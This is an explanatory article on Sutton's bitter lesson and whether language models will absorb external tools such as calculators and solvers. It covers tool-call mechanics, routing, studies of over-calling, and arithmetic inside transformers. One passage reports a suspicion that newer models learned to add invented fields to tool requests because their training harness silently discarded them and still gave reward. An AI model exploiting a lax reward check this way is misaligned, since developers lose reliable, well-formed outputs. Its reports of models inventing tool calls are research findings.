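# The bitter lesson and external tools: will general AI models absorb specialised programs?

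## What the bitter lesson claims and what it leaves open about tools

The bitter lesson is an argument about the history of artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Rich Sutton made in a March 2019 essay. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. He argues that general methods, which work across many domains and improve with more computation, eventually beat methods built on what people know about one domain. Many AI researchers and companies now use the essay to decide what is worth building.

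Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson" before language models routinely handed parts of their work to ordinary programs such as calculators. This is now common, and it is unclear how the essay applies to it. Larger models might eventually do the programs' work themselves, much as learned systems replaced hand-written rules in speech recognition. Or calling an exact program might simply be a good use of computation.

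### Language models and tools

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads and writes in tokens, units the size of a word or part of one. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens before it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a paper on how models learn the behaviour of unfamiliar tools, writes this as P(xₜ | x₍<t₎). Software uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. With further training, the same network can reason through problems and act on a user's behalf.

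Models do much of that reasoning in a chain of thought, the intermediate steps they write before answering. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so a model can use the chain as scratch paper. A model that cannot calculate 48 × 76 in a single prediction may still find the answer by writing out the partial products.

A deterministic tool is a program outside the model that returns the same output for the same input. Examples include a calculator, a solver (which looks for values that satisfy stated constraints), and a proof checker (which verifies every step of a formal proof). The word "tool" alone has a broader meaning. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to anything from a calculator to a scientific simulation engine or a full desktop environment.

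A model only produces text, so it needs other software to run a program for it. RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* defines the general pattern of a tool call, in which the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Other software executes the request outside the network and appends the result to the model's input, and the model carries on writing.

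Some tools supply information, while others only process it. A model asked for this morning's share price faces an information-bound task, because the figure is not in its training data or its input and no amount of computation will produce it. A model asked to multiply two twelve-digit numbers faces a computation-bound task, because the question contains everything needed to work out the answer. The question of whether models will absorb tools, meaning do the tools' work themselves without calling them, arises only for computation-bound tasks.

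### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, the computation available to researchers grows enormously. Sutton observes that most researchers nonetheless work as if it were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge of the domain would be one of the few ways to improve a system. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that if computing power per unit of cost or energy doubles every 18 months, it grows by about two orders of magnitude in ten years (2 to the power 6.7 is roughly 100).

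Sutton argues that building knowledge into a system helps at first and pleases the researcher, but that as available computation grows, the gains plateau and the built-in knowledge can hold back further progress. Encoding knowledge takes time away from work on methods that scale, researchers become committed to their approach, and the encoded knowledge complicates the system in ways that make extra computation harder to use. His deeper reason is that the world and the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so any simple account of space, objects or symmetry that a researcher writes into a system will fall short. He concludes that researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover such things itself.

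Two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows. Search tries options and follows their consequences, while learning adjusts a system using data or experience.

Sutton supports the pattern with four examples. In chess, a program that relied on deep search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced programs that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

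The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history rather than a proof. Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, objects that Sutton gives no date for "ultimately", so a method that wins in the end may be the wrong choice for the next ten years. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that the self-taught approach of DeepMind's later chess program AlphaZero would have lost badly to the 1997 champion machine if run on the computers of 1997. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Sutton himself said that the lesson was an empirical observation about 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

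### Are language models a case of the lesson?

Anna Rogers (2026) disputes the common claim that the success of large language models is the lesson's best confirmation, in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. Rogers distinguishes a soft reading of Sutton, that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches relying on computation, from a hard reading, that scale is all you need. Rogers doubts that many researchers in language processing seriously hold the hard view, because scaling has left many faults in place, such as factual errors and the failure to tell instructions apart from other input.

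The difference matters for tools. If scale is all you need, a large enough model will no longer need a calculator. The soft reading doesn't imply this, since a calculator is also a way of using computation.

Rogers then asks whether language models fit even the soft reading. Sutton wrote about the knowledge that researchers build into their systems, but not about the knowledge in training data, which for a language model originally comes from people. She considers chess and Go misleading analogies because a program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to learn from and get information of uniform quality, whereas text has to come from people who write for their own reasons. In her account, model-generated text does not remove this dependence. It can teach a model the form of a summary, for example, but the facts in the summary still have to come from people. She suggests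 that developers who select training data to raise the score on a particular benchmark have replaced the old practice of writing hundreds of rules with sampling hundreds of examples.

This argument is strong for language but weaker for calculation. Rogers limits her conclusion to domains where human knowledge is a large part of what a model has to capture, and contrasts these with "only world physics or abstract logic". Most deterministic tools work in the domains she excludes. A program can generate unlimited multiplication problems with correct answers, just as it can generate unlimited games of Go, so a shortage of human text does not by itself stop a model from learning to multiply.

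Sutton told Patel that language models use massive computation but also put in lots of human knowledge, and that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He would then count this as another instance of the lesson, with language models as the approach that was overtaken. He took the same position at MIT in May 2026. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he described his aim as an agent whose design "contains nothing specific to the world".

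In an exchange that bears directly on tools, Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and asked why the same training could not extend to other domains. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is computational, "more like standard planning", whereas the empirical world has to be learned. He returned to this in the Sequoia Capital interview, saying that in games and mathematics people already have the rules that lead from one state to the next. His example was Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks proofs. He thinks the field still lacks a system that learns such rules for itself and then plans with them.

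In the same interview, Sutton recalled a recent post on X in which he had tried to state the bitter lesson in 26 words. Paraphrasing it from memory, he said that AI researchers should not be distracted by human knowledge, as they have been many times, and should concentrate on methods that scale with computation, such as search and learning. He added, as the 2019 essay does not, that fancy algorithms may still be necessary but should scale with computation.

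### Why the essay does not settle the tool question

Some lines in the 2019 essay seem to count against tools. Sutton warns against "building in how we think we think", and wants agents that can discover as people do rather than agents that contain what people have discovered. Long multiplication and the laws of motion inside a physics simulator are both things people discovered.

Yet Sutton's opening example is a victory for a specialised machine, IBM's Deep Blue. He writes that the winning approach in chess used "special hardware and software". Nielsen, who calls Deep Blue a hybrid, adds that it examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which drew on expert knowledge of chess. Sutton can fairly reply that search made the difference and that later programs managed without the hand-made features. But he still counts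 a program that could only play chess as a win for general methods because its method was search, and a modern constraint solver has at least as good a claim to be counted that way.

Sutton argues that built-in knowledge plateaus because the world is more complex than any description a researcher can write down. This explanation also fits some tools better than others. It does not apply to a multiplication routine, which is exactly right for every input it accepts, so further learning could not improve its answers. But the rules in a simulator of traffic or weather simplify a world that will not always follow them. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation of the world is "microscopic" beside the real thing. In the same conversation, his co-founder Khurram Javed said that agents should learn from "simulators they make themselves", which they could correct when a prediction failed. Their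 interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that self-driving companies had trained their systems largely in simulation, with good results. Javed responded by asking how many engineers it had taken to build the simulation and keep repairing it. They were disputing who maintains the model of the world, a question that does not arise for a calculator because it does not model the world.

Cheaper computation lets developers train larger networks, but it also lets a solver explore more possibilities in the same time, so it does not favour the model over the tool. Nielsen notes that nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators or operating systems, and that better algorithms have done far more than faster chips to advance the factoring of large integers. He thinks that excluding such cases as "not AI" would define the problem away.

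Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, applies the essay directly to tools in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (2025). He sees nothing in Sutton's argument to suggest that writing and running code is a worse way to do a task than "a lot of linear algebra", meaning the computation inside a network. His example is counting a letter in a word, which early language models were notorious for getting wrong. A model that cannot count the letters can still write a one-line program that does. A better model can count them unaided, but Brooker puts the cost per example at about six orders of magnitude higher. He gives no working for the figure, but the gap is plainly large, since the program runs a few machine instructions while the model performs billions of multiplications for every token. Brooker also forecasts that systems of models and tools can do things that models alone never will, which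 is a much riskier claim than the one about cost.

Brooker defends tools against the charge of building in human thought by saying that they encode what computer science has learned about "the way the universe works", not the way people think. In a footnote, he concedes part of the charge for SAT solvers, which look for a combination of true and false values that makes a logical formula true. The core procedure sets a variable, follows the consequences and backs up when it meets a contradiction, and Brooker considers it about as computation-heavy as a method can be. But the rules of thumb that programmers wrote for choosing the next variable may well reflect how people think they think, and he expects that more computation could find better ones.

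His concession means that the bitter lesson may instead apply inside the tool, where learned guidance could replace hand-written guidance while the exact procedure around it stays the same. The tool would then improve by the method Sutton recommends without being absorbed into the general model.

### Three predictions under one phrase

"Models will absorb tools" can mean at least three things. Suppose a university asks a model to schedule 200 exams so that no student has two at once.

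| Prediction | What happens with the exams | Who wrote the procedure | What executes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal execution | The model works out the timetable in its weights or chain of thought | Nobody; training produced it | The network |
| Program writing | The model writes a search program for this timetable and has it run | The model | An ordinary processor |
| Tool choice | The model translates the exam rules into the input of an existing solver | People | An ordinary processor |

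Only internal execution is absorption in the strict sense. To test it, researchers have to switch the tools off and make the problems steadily larger. Average scores are a poor guide, because a user who replaces a calculator with a model needs every answer to be right. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (January 2026) instead measures how large the problems can get before a model makes its first error, which it calls the zero-error horizon. According to the paper, an agent with a calculator may have an infinite horizon for multiplication. Internal execution would gain support if the horizons of unaided models grew to cover the sizes people need, at a price that could compete with a tool call. A model might be able to do the work but still be too expensive to use for it. Doing the work inside the model also has practical advantages. According to the same paper, a system without tool calls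 is simpler and easier to maintain, and it avoids the errors a model can make when it fits a tool's result back into its reasoning.

When a model writes its own programs, it does the toolmaker's job, but the programs still run outside the model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes early forms of this approach. In Program of Thoughts, the model generates a program that produces the final answer when run. In Test-Time Tool Evolution, a system writes, verifies and refines its own tools while it works on scientific problems. A fair test of whether models can replace toolmakers would give the model a programming language without specialised libraries and compare its programs with the best human-built solver on the same problems. A script that imports an existing solver is evidence only of tool choice. The same is true of the scripts in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool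 Calling* (2026), which tests whether models do better when they call tools through Python code or through a fixed data format, because the benchmark supplies the functions in both conditions.

Tool choice keeps the human-built programs but lets the model decide which work goes to each, replacing human instructions about when to use them. This is the prediction that looks most like Sutton's four histories. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) describes this happening. Companies built elaborate systems to feed models the right information at the right moment, and models then learned to look for it themselves. Templates that walked a model through a task step by step also lost much of their value. Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that people would have to design the organisation of AI agents too, and admits he was wrong. In these examples, models replaced the human plan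 for the work without needing to replace the search engines and databases they consult. A test of this prediction would compare models that route work freely with systems that follow hand-written routing rules, giving both the same tools.

The word "model" can blur the distinction between a network and its tools. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) expects that people will soon use "language model" to mean what they now call a scaffold, which is a network together with the software around it. If a company sells a network and a code interpreter as one product, the product can multiply without an outside calculator even though the network is unchanged. A test of internal execution therefore has to examine the network alone.

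Counting tool calls also does not, by itself, show whether a model has absorbed a tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) uses a sensible working rule that a model should call a tool less often for problems it can solve more reliably unaided. The study estimates this reliability from 1,024 attempts. A model that breaks the rule may use Python for sums it would have got right anyway, so its calls would hide an ability it already has. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* observes that a model with a calculator available may make the opposite mistake, multiplying small numbers itself and getting them wrong. Fewer calls are therefore evidence of absorption only if the model stays accurate without them.

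## How a model calls an external program and decides whether to

Suppose a customer asks what 48,317 machine parts cost at 92,654 won each, and a developer has given the model a multiplication program. The task is computation-bound, since the question contains both numbers, and the answer is 4,476,763,318 won. To get it from the program, the model and the surrounding software have to exchange text several times, and each exchange can introduce an error unrelated to the multiplication.

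### One call from start to finish

The developer's software sends the model the customer's question along with a description of the tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, a description contains a name, an explanation of what the program does and when to use it, and a schema that lists the permitted arguments and their types. Here the name could be `multiply` and the arguments two whole numbers, `a` and `b`. The description enters the model's input as text, in a syntax the model saw in training, and is the model's only source of information about this particular program. OpenAI bills the description as input tokens.

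The model then predicts tokens as usual. They may form the start of an ordinary answer, or they may form a request:

`{"name": "multiply", "arguments": {"a": 48317, "b": 92654}}`

This is JSON, a text format for labelled values that programs can read easily. The network produces it the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that it fits the schema. *Better Models*, by the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), describes two ways to deal with this. Software can check the finished request and reject a bad one, or it can work while the model is writing and block any token that would break the schema. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a version of the second method, called strict mode.

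Once the request is complete, software outside the network runs the program. *OpaqueToolsBench* writes the request as c = ⟨n, args⟩, a tool's name with its arguments, and the result as r = e(args), where e is the program. The software then calls the model again with an input that contains the tool description, the question, the request and the result, with an identifier that links the result to the request. The model then either answers the customer or writes another request.

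### Where a call can fail

The model may not call the program at all. It may multiply in its own text instead and drop a digit. Models sometimes get additions wrong even when they have a code tool. The model may also call the program for a sum it would have got right without it.

A model may also choose the wrong tool. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) compared six models as the tool-calling part of a healthcare assistant. Nearly all their tool calls had a valid form, but the models differed in whether they picked the right tool, filled in the right arguments and made no call when no tool applied. One model asked for clarification when a request was ambiguous, and so missed some calls it should have made. Another guessed the most likely meaning and did worse on the ambiguous cases.

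Wrong arguments are harder to notice. If the model writes 48,371 for 48,317, the request is still valid, so the program runs normally and the customer gets the price of a different order. Badly formed requests produce an error, but they can be very common when the format is unfamiliar. In *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched the expected call on only 5.7% of questions from a standard tool-calling benchmark, because the software could not parse most of its requests. With three worked examples in the prompt, the model reached 61.6%.

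The last risk is that the model miscopies or ignores the ten digits the program returns. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave a calculator to Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for word problems with large numbers. The model used the calculator on 97% of the problems and got 2% right. When the researchers capped its calls at 20% of the problems, its score rose to 14%. The calculator was always exact, but the model scored higher with fewer calls because it so often failed to use the results.

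### Routing by rule and routing by training

Routing means deciding whether to send a piece of work to the model or to a tool, and which tool to use. A programmer can set a rule in advance, such as sending every message with a multiplication sign to the calculator. Such a rule is predictable and takes little compute, but it misses the customer's question about machine parts, which contains no multiplication sign.

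Early systems handled this decision in different ways. MRKL (2022), from AI21 Labs, used a separate router to choose among specialist modules. Program-aided language models (2023) wrote a program for every problem, which a Python interpreter then ran. *Toolformer* (2023) trained the model itself to decide when and how to call a tool, using example calls that had made the text after them easier to predict.

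Most current systems let the model decide whether to call an external program, but programmers still shape that choice by making some of the decisions themselves. OpenAI advises developers to offer fewer than about 20 functions at the start of a turn, to merge functions that always run one after the other, and not to ask the model for an argument that the software already has.

Learned routing handles phrasing that no programmer foresaw, but it can also respond to phrasing that should not matter. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) varied the wording of the prompt and recorded how often models called a tool. On problems about graphs, the call rate of Qwen2.5 72B, a large open model, differed by 99 percentage points between wordings. The difference vanished when the same closing sentence replaced each prompt's own instructions on the format of the answer. The tool's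 description also affected the call rate. Microsoft's Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% or 77% of cases, depending on which of three descriptions it was given. So a developer cannot assume that frequent tool calls mean the problems were hard for the model.

### Requests in JSON and requests as code

In the usual JSON format, the model writes one object for each call. If a second call depends on the first result, the software has to run the model again in between. Alternatively, the software can present the tools as functions in a programming language, and the model can write a script that calls them. Anthropic's guide *Programmatic tool calling* gives the example of checking the expenses of 20 employees against their budgets. Direct calls take 20 rounds, and the model has to read thousands of expense items. A single script can instead make all 20 requests and return only the names of those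 who overspent. The script pauses at each call until the result arrives, and the model receives only the final output.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* compares the two formats on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026. The researchers, at PricewaterhouseCoopers, used 309 questions from version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard benchmark that measures whether a model requests the right functions with the right arguments. The questions, functions and automatic scorer were the same for both formats. Each model got one turn per question in either format. The software stopped a model writing code as soon as its script had run, so the model couldn't read its error messages and try again.

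Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. The selection below includes the other three.

| Model | JSON, % correct | Code, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9 | 87.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini failed because of a trivial formatting error. In scripts of more than one line, they wrote the two characters `\n` instead of an actual line break, so Python rejected the script. These failures lower Python's average enough to put JSON slightly ahead across all 14 models, at 78.6% against 77.0%.

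Success with code follows a model's generation less closely than the researchers conclude. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, makes the line-break mistake, while the smaller GPT-5-nano, released in August 2025, does not. The two GPT-5.6 models with the largest gains score eight to ten points below GPT-4o with JSON, and their scores with code roughly match GPT-4o's JSON score. Some of the apparent progress with code therefore comes from a decline with JSON.

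The case for code is stronger when a task needs many calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made every call when asked for up to 70 independent calls at once in JSON. Its score fell to 75% at 72 calls and to zero at 100, but it was perfect at both sizes when it used code. GPT-5.6 Sol had no such limit in JSON. In these tests, code used more tokens than JSON below about 26 calls and fewer above.

These results cover only the writing of requests, because the benchmark's functions just return their arguments. One task asks for the circumference of a circle and then for the perimeter of a square with that length as its side. The circumference function doesn't calculate anything, so the model's script has to work out 2π × 7 itself before it can make the second call. Anthropic's figures come from agents whose calls return real results, and they show a similar pattern in cost. On a project-management benchmark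 with 75 tools, making the calls from code cut billed input tokens by about 38% without changing accuracy. On customer-service tasks that need only one or two calls per turn, it left scores unchanged and raised the cost by about 8%.

These results support a limited version of Sutton's argument. A call format that people designed for language models is losing ground to programming, a general skill that models learn from extensive training on code. The functions that the models call are still external programs.

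A learned interface brings its own problem, however, which Ronacher ran into in July 2026 while working on Pi, a coding agent that can run on different companies' models. Pi's editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that do not exist, such as `requireUnique` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the request. In the failed requests he inspected, the edit itself was correct. When he continued one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Older Claude models did not make the mistake.

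Ronacher suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models inside its own coding product, Claude Code, or something close to it. The editing tool there has a simpler layout with one optional extra field, and the product silently discards fields it does not recognise. A model trained this way could invent fields and still receive its reward. Anthropic does not publish the training set-up that would confirm this hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits earlier work on a model called Hammer, cited in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which found that models overfit to the naming habits of the functions in their training data. Strict mode removed the fault in Ronacher's tests. In *Better Models*, Simon Willison (2026) commented on the post and asked whether independent coding agents should now carry several editing tools and use whichever suits the model, since OpenAI trains its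 models on a different one. Developers would then be designing interfaces by hand again, to match how each supplier trains its models.

### The routing decision as a formula

A call is worth making when it raises the chance of a correct answer by enough to cover what it costs. Let p_model be the probability that the model answers correctly unaided, p_tool the probability that it answers correctly if it calls, and V the value of a correct answer compared with a wrong one. The expected value of calling is p_tool × V minus the cost of calling, and the expected value of not calling is p_model × V minus the cost of answering unaided. Calling is therefore better when

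(p_tool − p_model) × V > extra cost of calling.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* derives the same condition in slightly different notation. The extra cost includes the tokens in the tool description, the second run of the model, the delay and any fee for the tool. This cost can be negative if the model would otherwise need a long chain of thought.

p_tool describes the whole exchange between the model and the program, so it can be below 1 even when the program is exact. If a single failure ruins the answer, p_tool is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the model makes a valid request, that a valid request has the right arguments, and that the model then uses the result correctly. If each is 0.99, p_tool is about 0.97.

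The table works through some invented cases in which a call costs an extra $0.002.

| Case | p_model | p_tool | Gain × value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 × 17, worth $0.10 | 0.999 | 0.970 | −$0.003 | Answer unaided |
| Medium-sized product, worth $0.10 | 0.960 | 0.970 | $0.001 | Answer unaided |
| Same product on an invoice, worth $10 | 0.960 | 0.970 | $0.10 | Call |
| Same invoice, but a fifth of requests have an invalid form | 0.960 | 0.784 | −$1.76 | Answer unaided |
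| 48,317 × 92,654 on an invoice, worth $10 | 0.600 | 0.970 | $3.70 | Call |

For 23 × 17, the model should not call the tool even if it is free. For the medium-sized product, the best choice changes when a correct answer is worth about 19 cents. The fourth case uses a failure rate like the one Ronacher saw, and not calling is best again, even though the calculator and the model's arithmetic are the same. A single retry that fails independently of the first attempt raises p_tool only to 0.94, which is still too low. Strict mode would make every request valid, raising p_tool to 0.98 and making the call worthwhile again.

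As unaided models improve, p_model rises and the possible gain from a tool shrinks, since p_tool cannot exceed 1. Wu and colleagues likewise say that the model's need for a tool sets an upper limit on the tool's usefulness. This limit matters most when errors cost little. But if an error costs $10,000 and a call costs a fifth of a cent, a tool that prevents one error per million calls still pays for itself.

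### How badly models route

To apply the formula, a model would need reasonable estimates of both probabilities before it answers. Several studies have compared models' choices about calling a program with the results they got with and without it.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* had models attempt each question in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, eight times without tools. It classed a question as simple for a model if the model answered correctly in at least half of its attempts, and as complex otherwise. The models then tried the questions again with an optional Python interpreter.

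| Model | Simple: % correct without → with tool | Calls per simple question | Complex: % correct without → with tool | Calls per complex question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3 → 95.0 | 0.10 | 11.2 → 17.0 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0 → 86.5 | 0.86 | 11.9 → 62.9 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0 → 72.8 | 0.44 | 23.4 → 68.5 | 0.33 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2 → 90.2 | 0.09 | 26.1 → 54.5 | 0.10 |
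| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6 → 39.4 | 0.70 | 23.2 → 8.9 | 0.58 |

The study concludes that tools help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, but the accuracy figures only partly support this. GLM-4.6 gained 28 percentage points on complex questions while making only one call for every ten of them, so calls can explain at most about a third of the gain. The way the study sorted the questions probably explains some of the rest. A question counts as complex if the model happened to miss it in its unaided attempts, and the model will tend to do better on such a question the next time, with or without a tool. The same effect would lower the scores on simple questions. It doesn't affect the number of calls, which hardly changed with difficulty. The six leading commercial models in the study averaged 0.53 calls per simple question and 0.58 per complex one.

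A finer comparison of how often each model used tools on a problem and how reliably it solved that problem without them showed the same pattern. Qwen3-8B made about 2.2 calls per question on problems it almost always solved without help, but often made none on those it almost never solved.

The study traces over-calling to models misjudging what they can do and to training that rewards only a correct final answer. Such training doesn't penalise calls, so under the formula any gain in accuracy, however small, justifies another call. During this training, a 7-billion-parameter model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calls per problem.

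The researchers tested a remedy for each cause. To correct the misjudgement, they took pairs of solutions to the same problem and trained the model to prefer the one with fewer calls. For ReTool-32B, a model trained to reason with code, calls fell by 82.8% and accuracy rose by 3 points. To correct the incentive, they deducted 0.05 from the reward for each call in a correct solution. That cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, while average accuracy changed by about a point in either direction. On one set of competition problems, though, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 40.0% to 35.8%. This penalty builds the formula's extra-cost term into training, so the model learns to make fewer calls while keeping access to the tool.

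Wu and colleagues tested seven models with web search and with a calculator, using three sets of questions for each tool. Each model answered every question without the tool, with a compulsory call, and when free to choose whether to call it. The researchers then calculated the best possible routing in hindsight by taking the better result, with or without the tool, for each question. One of the search sets asked for descriptions of people, places and other subjects taken from real chat logs, so it was largely information-bound. On that set, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with compulsory search and 0.85 when it chose for itself, against 0.94 for the best choices in hindsight. The 0.94 overstates what perfect routing could achieve, because the better of two attempts can score higher through luck as well as good routing.

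Search could also make answers worse. With search, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved on 44% of the questions it had answered poorly or only partly well from memory, but got worse on 32% of those it had answered well. On the synthetic multiplication problems, calling a calculator rarely hurt when the model used the result properly, but several models called it on nearly every problem, including those they could already solve.

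The study also comes close to testing learned routing against a hand-written rule. "Always search" is about the simplest rule a programmer could write, and on the questions about people and places it did at least as well as letting the model choose, for all seven models. Mistral Small 3.1 did much better with the rule, scoring 0.83 instead of 0.70, because it never searched when given the choice. The rule uses far more searches, so it does at least as well on accuracy but not necessarily on the formula. Its advantage also doesn't carry over to arithmetic. On word problems with large numbers, Gemma 3 27B called the calculator 94% of the time and scored 0.56, slightly below the 0.58 it reached when the researchers limited its calls to 40% of the problems.

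Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, examined what a model does when it should not call a tool. Their 3,652 test questions all need information from outside the model, such as live data or a customer database. The model should call a tool if a suitable one is present, ask a follow-up question if the user left out a necessary detail, and admit that it can't answer if no tool fits. A direct answer is always wrong, because the model would have to make it up. On a subset of 300 questions, GPT-4o chose the right kind of response 61% of the time. When a question came with no tools, it still wrote a call in 26% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B did so in 67% of cases on the full test.

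When Ross and colleagues added examples of not calling a tool to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model, the model overcorrected. Its score on ordinary BFCL questions, where it should call a tool, fell from 62.2% to 57.5%. Training on pairs of better and worse responses kept that score at 62.5% and cut calls to non-existent tools from 19% to 1.2%. Their benchmark deliberately leaves out arithmetic, because a model may be able to do a sum unaided, and the right choice then depends on how the user weighs accuracy against cost. It therefore tests whether models call a tool when one fits, but not whether they skip the call when they can do without it.

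Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test for that in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. Its 18 task types range from sums like 20 + 20 to trillion-scale arithmetic, and from working out the output of a one-line program to that of a long loop. Telling a model that tools are expensive reduced its calls on hard tasks as well as easy ones. For one 4-billion-parameter model, each avoided call lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool helped only partly, and two Llama models then described the call they would make but didn't make it.

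Yet models seem to contain the information needed for better decisions. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a question, to predict whether the model would fail without a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for six models. Based on its prediction, the researchers began the model's reply with a statement either that it could solve the problem directly or that it needed a tool. Calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points. Wu and colleagues had mixed results with a similar classifier. It improved Gemma's score on the large-number problems from 0.56 to 0.59 while cutting its calls from 94% to 29%, but it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.43. The researchers could predict whether a model needed help much better than whether a call would help, which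 also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it.

Altering a model's activations directly is riskier. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, shifted models' activations towards the right decision on the *When2Call* questions. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, this produced 55 more correct decisions overall, but it also made 52 of the 93 initially correct decisions it was applied to wrong.

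### Whether better models route better

If routing improved along with general ability, these faults would disappear without special remedies. The evidence that it does is mixed. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, leading commercial models ignored irrelevant tools 80% of the time and open models 63%. GPT-5.2 also made far fewer calls on easy sums than most of the others. But Ross and colleagues found practically no difference between versions of Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters, which scored 49%, 51% and 49%. *AuditKIT* (2026) found that the 14-billion-parameter version declined irrelevant requests more often than the 7-billion one, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B made 864.

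GPT-5.5 is the strongest model in any of these studies of when to call a tool, yet the gap between its free choice and the best choice in hindsight was 0.09, the same as for GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models may do better, but there is no strong reason to expect this from scale alone, because a model that solves more problems unaided must also learn a new boundary between what it can and cannot do. Training that rewards only correct answers does not teach it where that boundary lies. The remedies come closer to teaching this because they use the model's own attempts. The classifiers are trained on whether it succeeded without the tool, and the preference pairs and call penalties favour correct solutions that used fewer calls. These methods apply learning from experience, in Sutton's sense, to the choice of tool, and developers would have to repeat the training as each new model's abilities change.

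## How models do arithmetic without a calculator

Addition and multiplication are the simplest computation-bound tasks for testing absorption. Each answer is either right or wrong, and researchers can make the numbers as long as they like, so they can measure how far absorption has gone.

### Why a product is hard to produce in one pass

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that use a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Each run of the network, called a pass, goes through a fixed number of layers, so the model can do only a fixed amount of computation before it produces the next token.

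Take 4,831 × 9,265. In long multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other, which makes 16 small products. If the digits of the two numbers are aᵢ and bⱼ, counted from the right and starting at zero, the products that belong in column k add up to

sₖ = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k.

In long multiplication, adding a column's digit products to the carry from the column on its right gives a running sum. The last digit of that sum goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. In 4,831 × 9,265 = 44,759,215, the four products in the thousands column are 1 × 9, 3 × 2, 8 × 6 and 4 × 5, which add up to 83. A carry of 6 brings the running sum to 89, so the thousands digit of the answer is 9 and 8 carries over. The carry of 6 came from the six products further right, so the thousands digit depends on ten of the 16 products, whereas the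 units digit depends on only one.

Language models usually write numbers from left to right, so they must produce the leading digit first, even though a carry from the digits to its right can change it. Tokens make arithmetic harder still, because the same token can stand for different values. According to *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number from the left into three-digit tokens, with any remaining one or two digits in a last token. The number 48,317 becomes 483 and 17, while 483,170 becomes 483 and 170, so the token 483 stands for 48,300 in the first number and 483,000 in the second.

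### Small networks that learn to multiply

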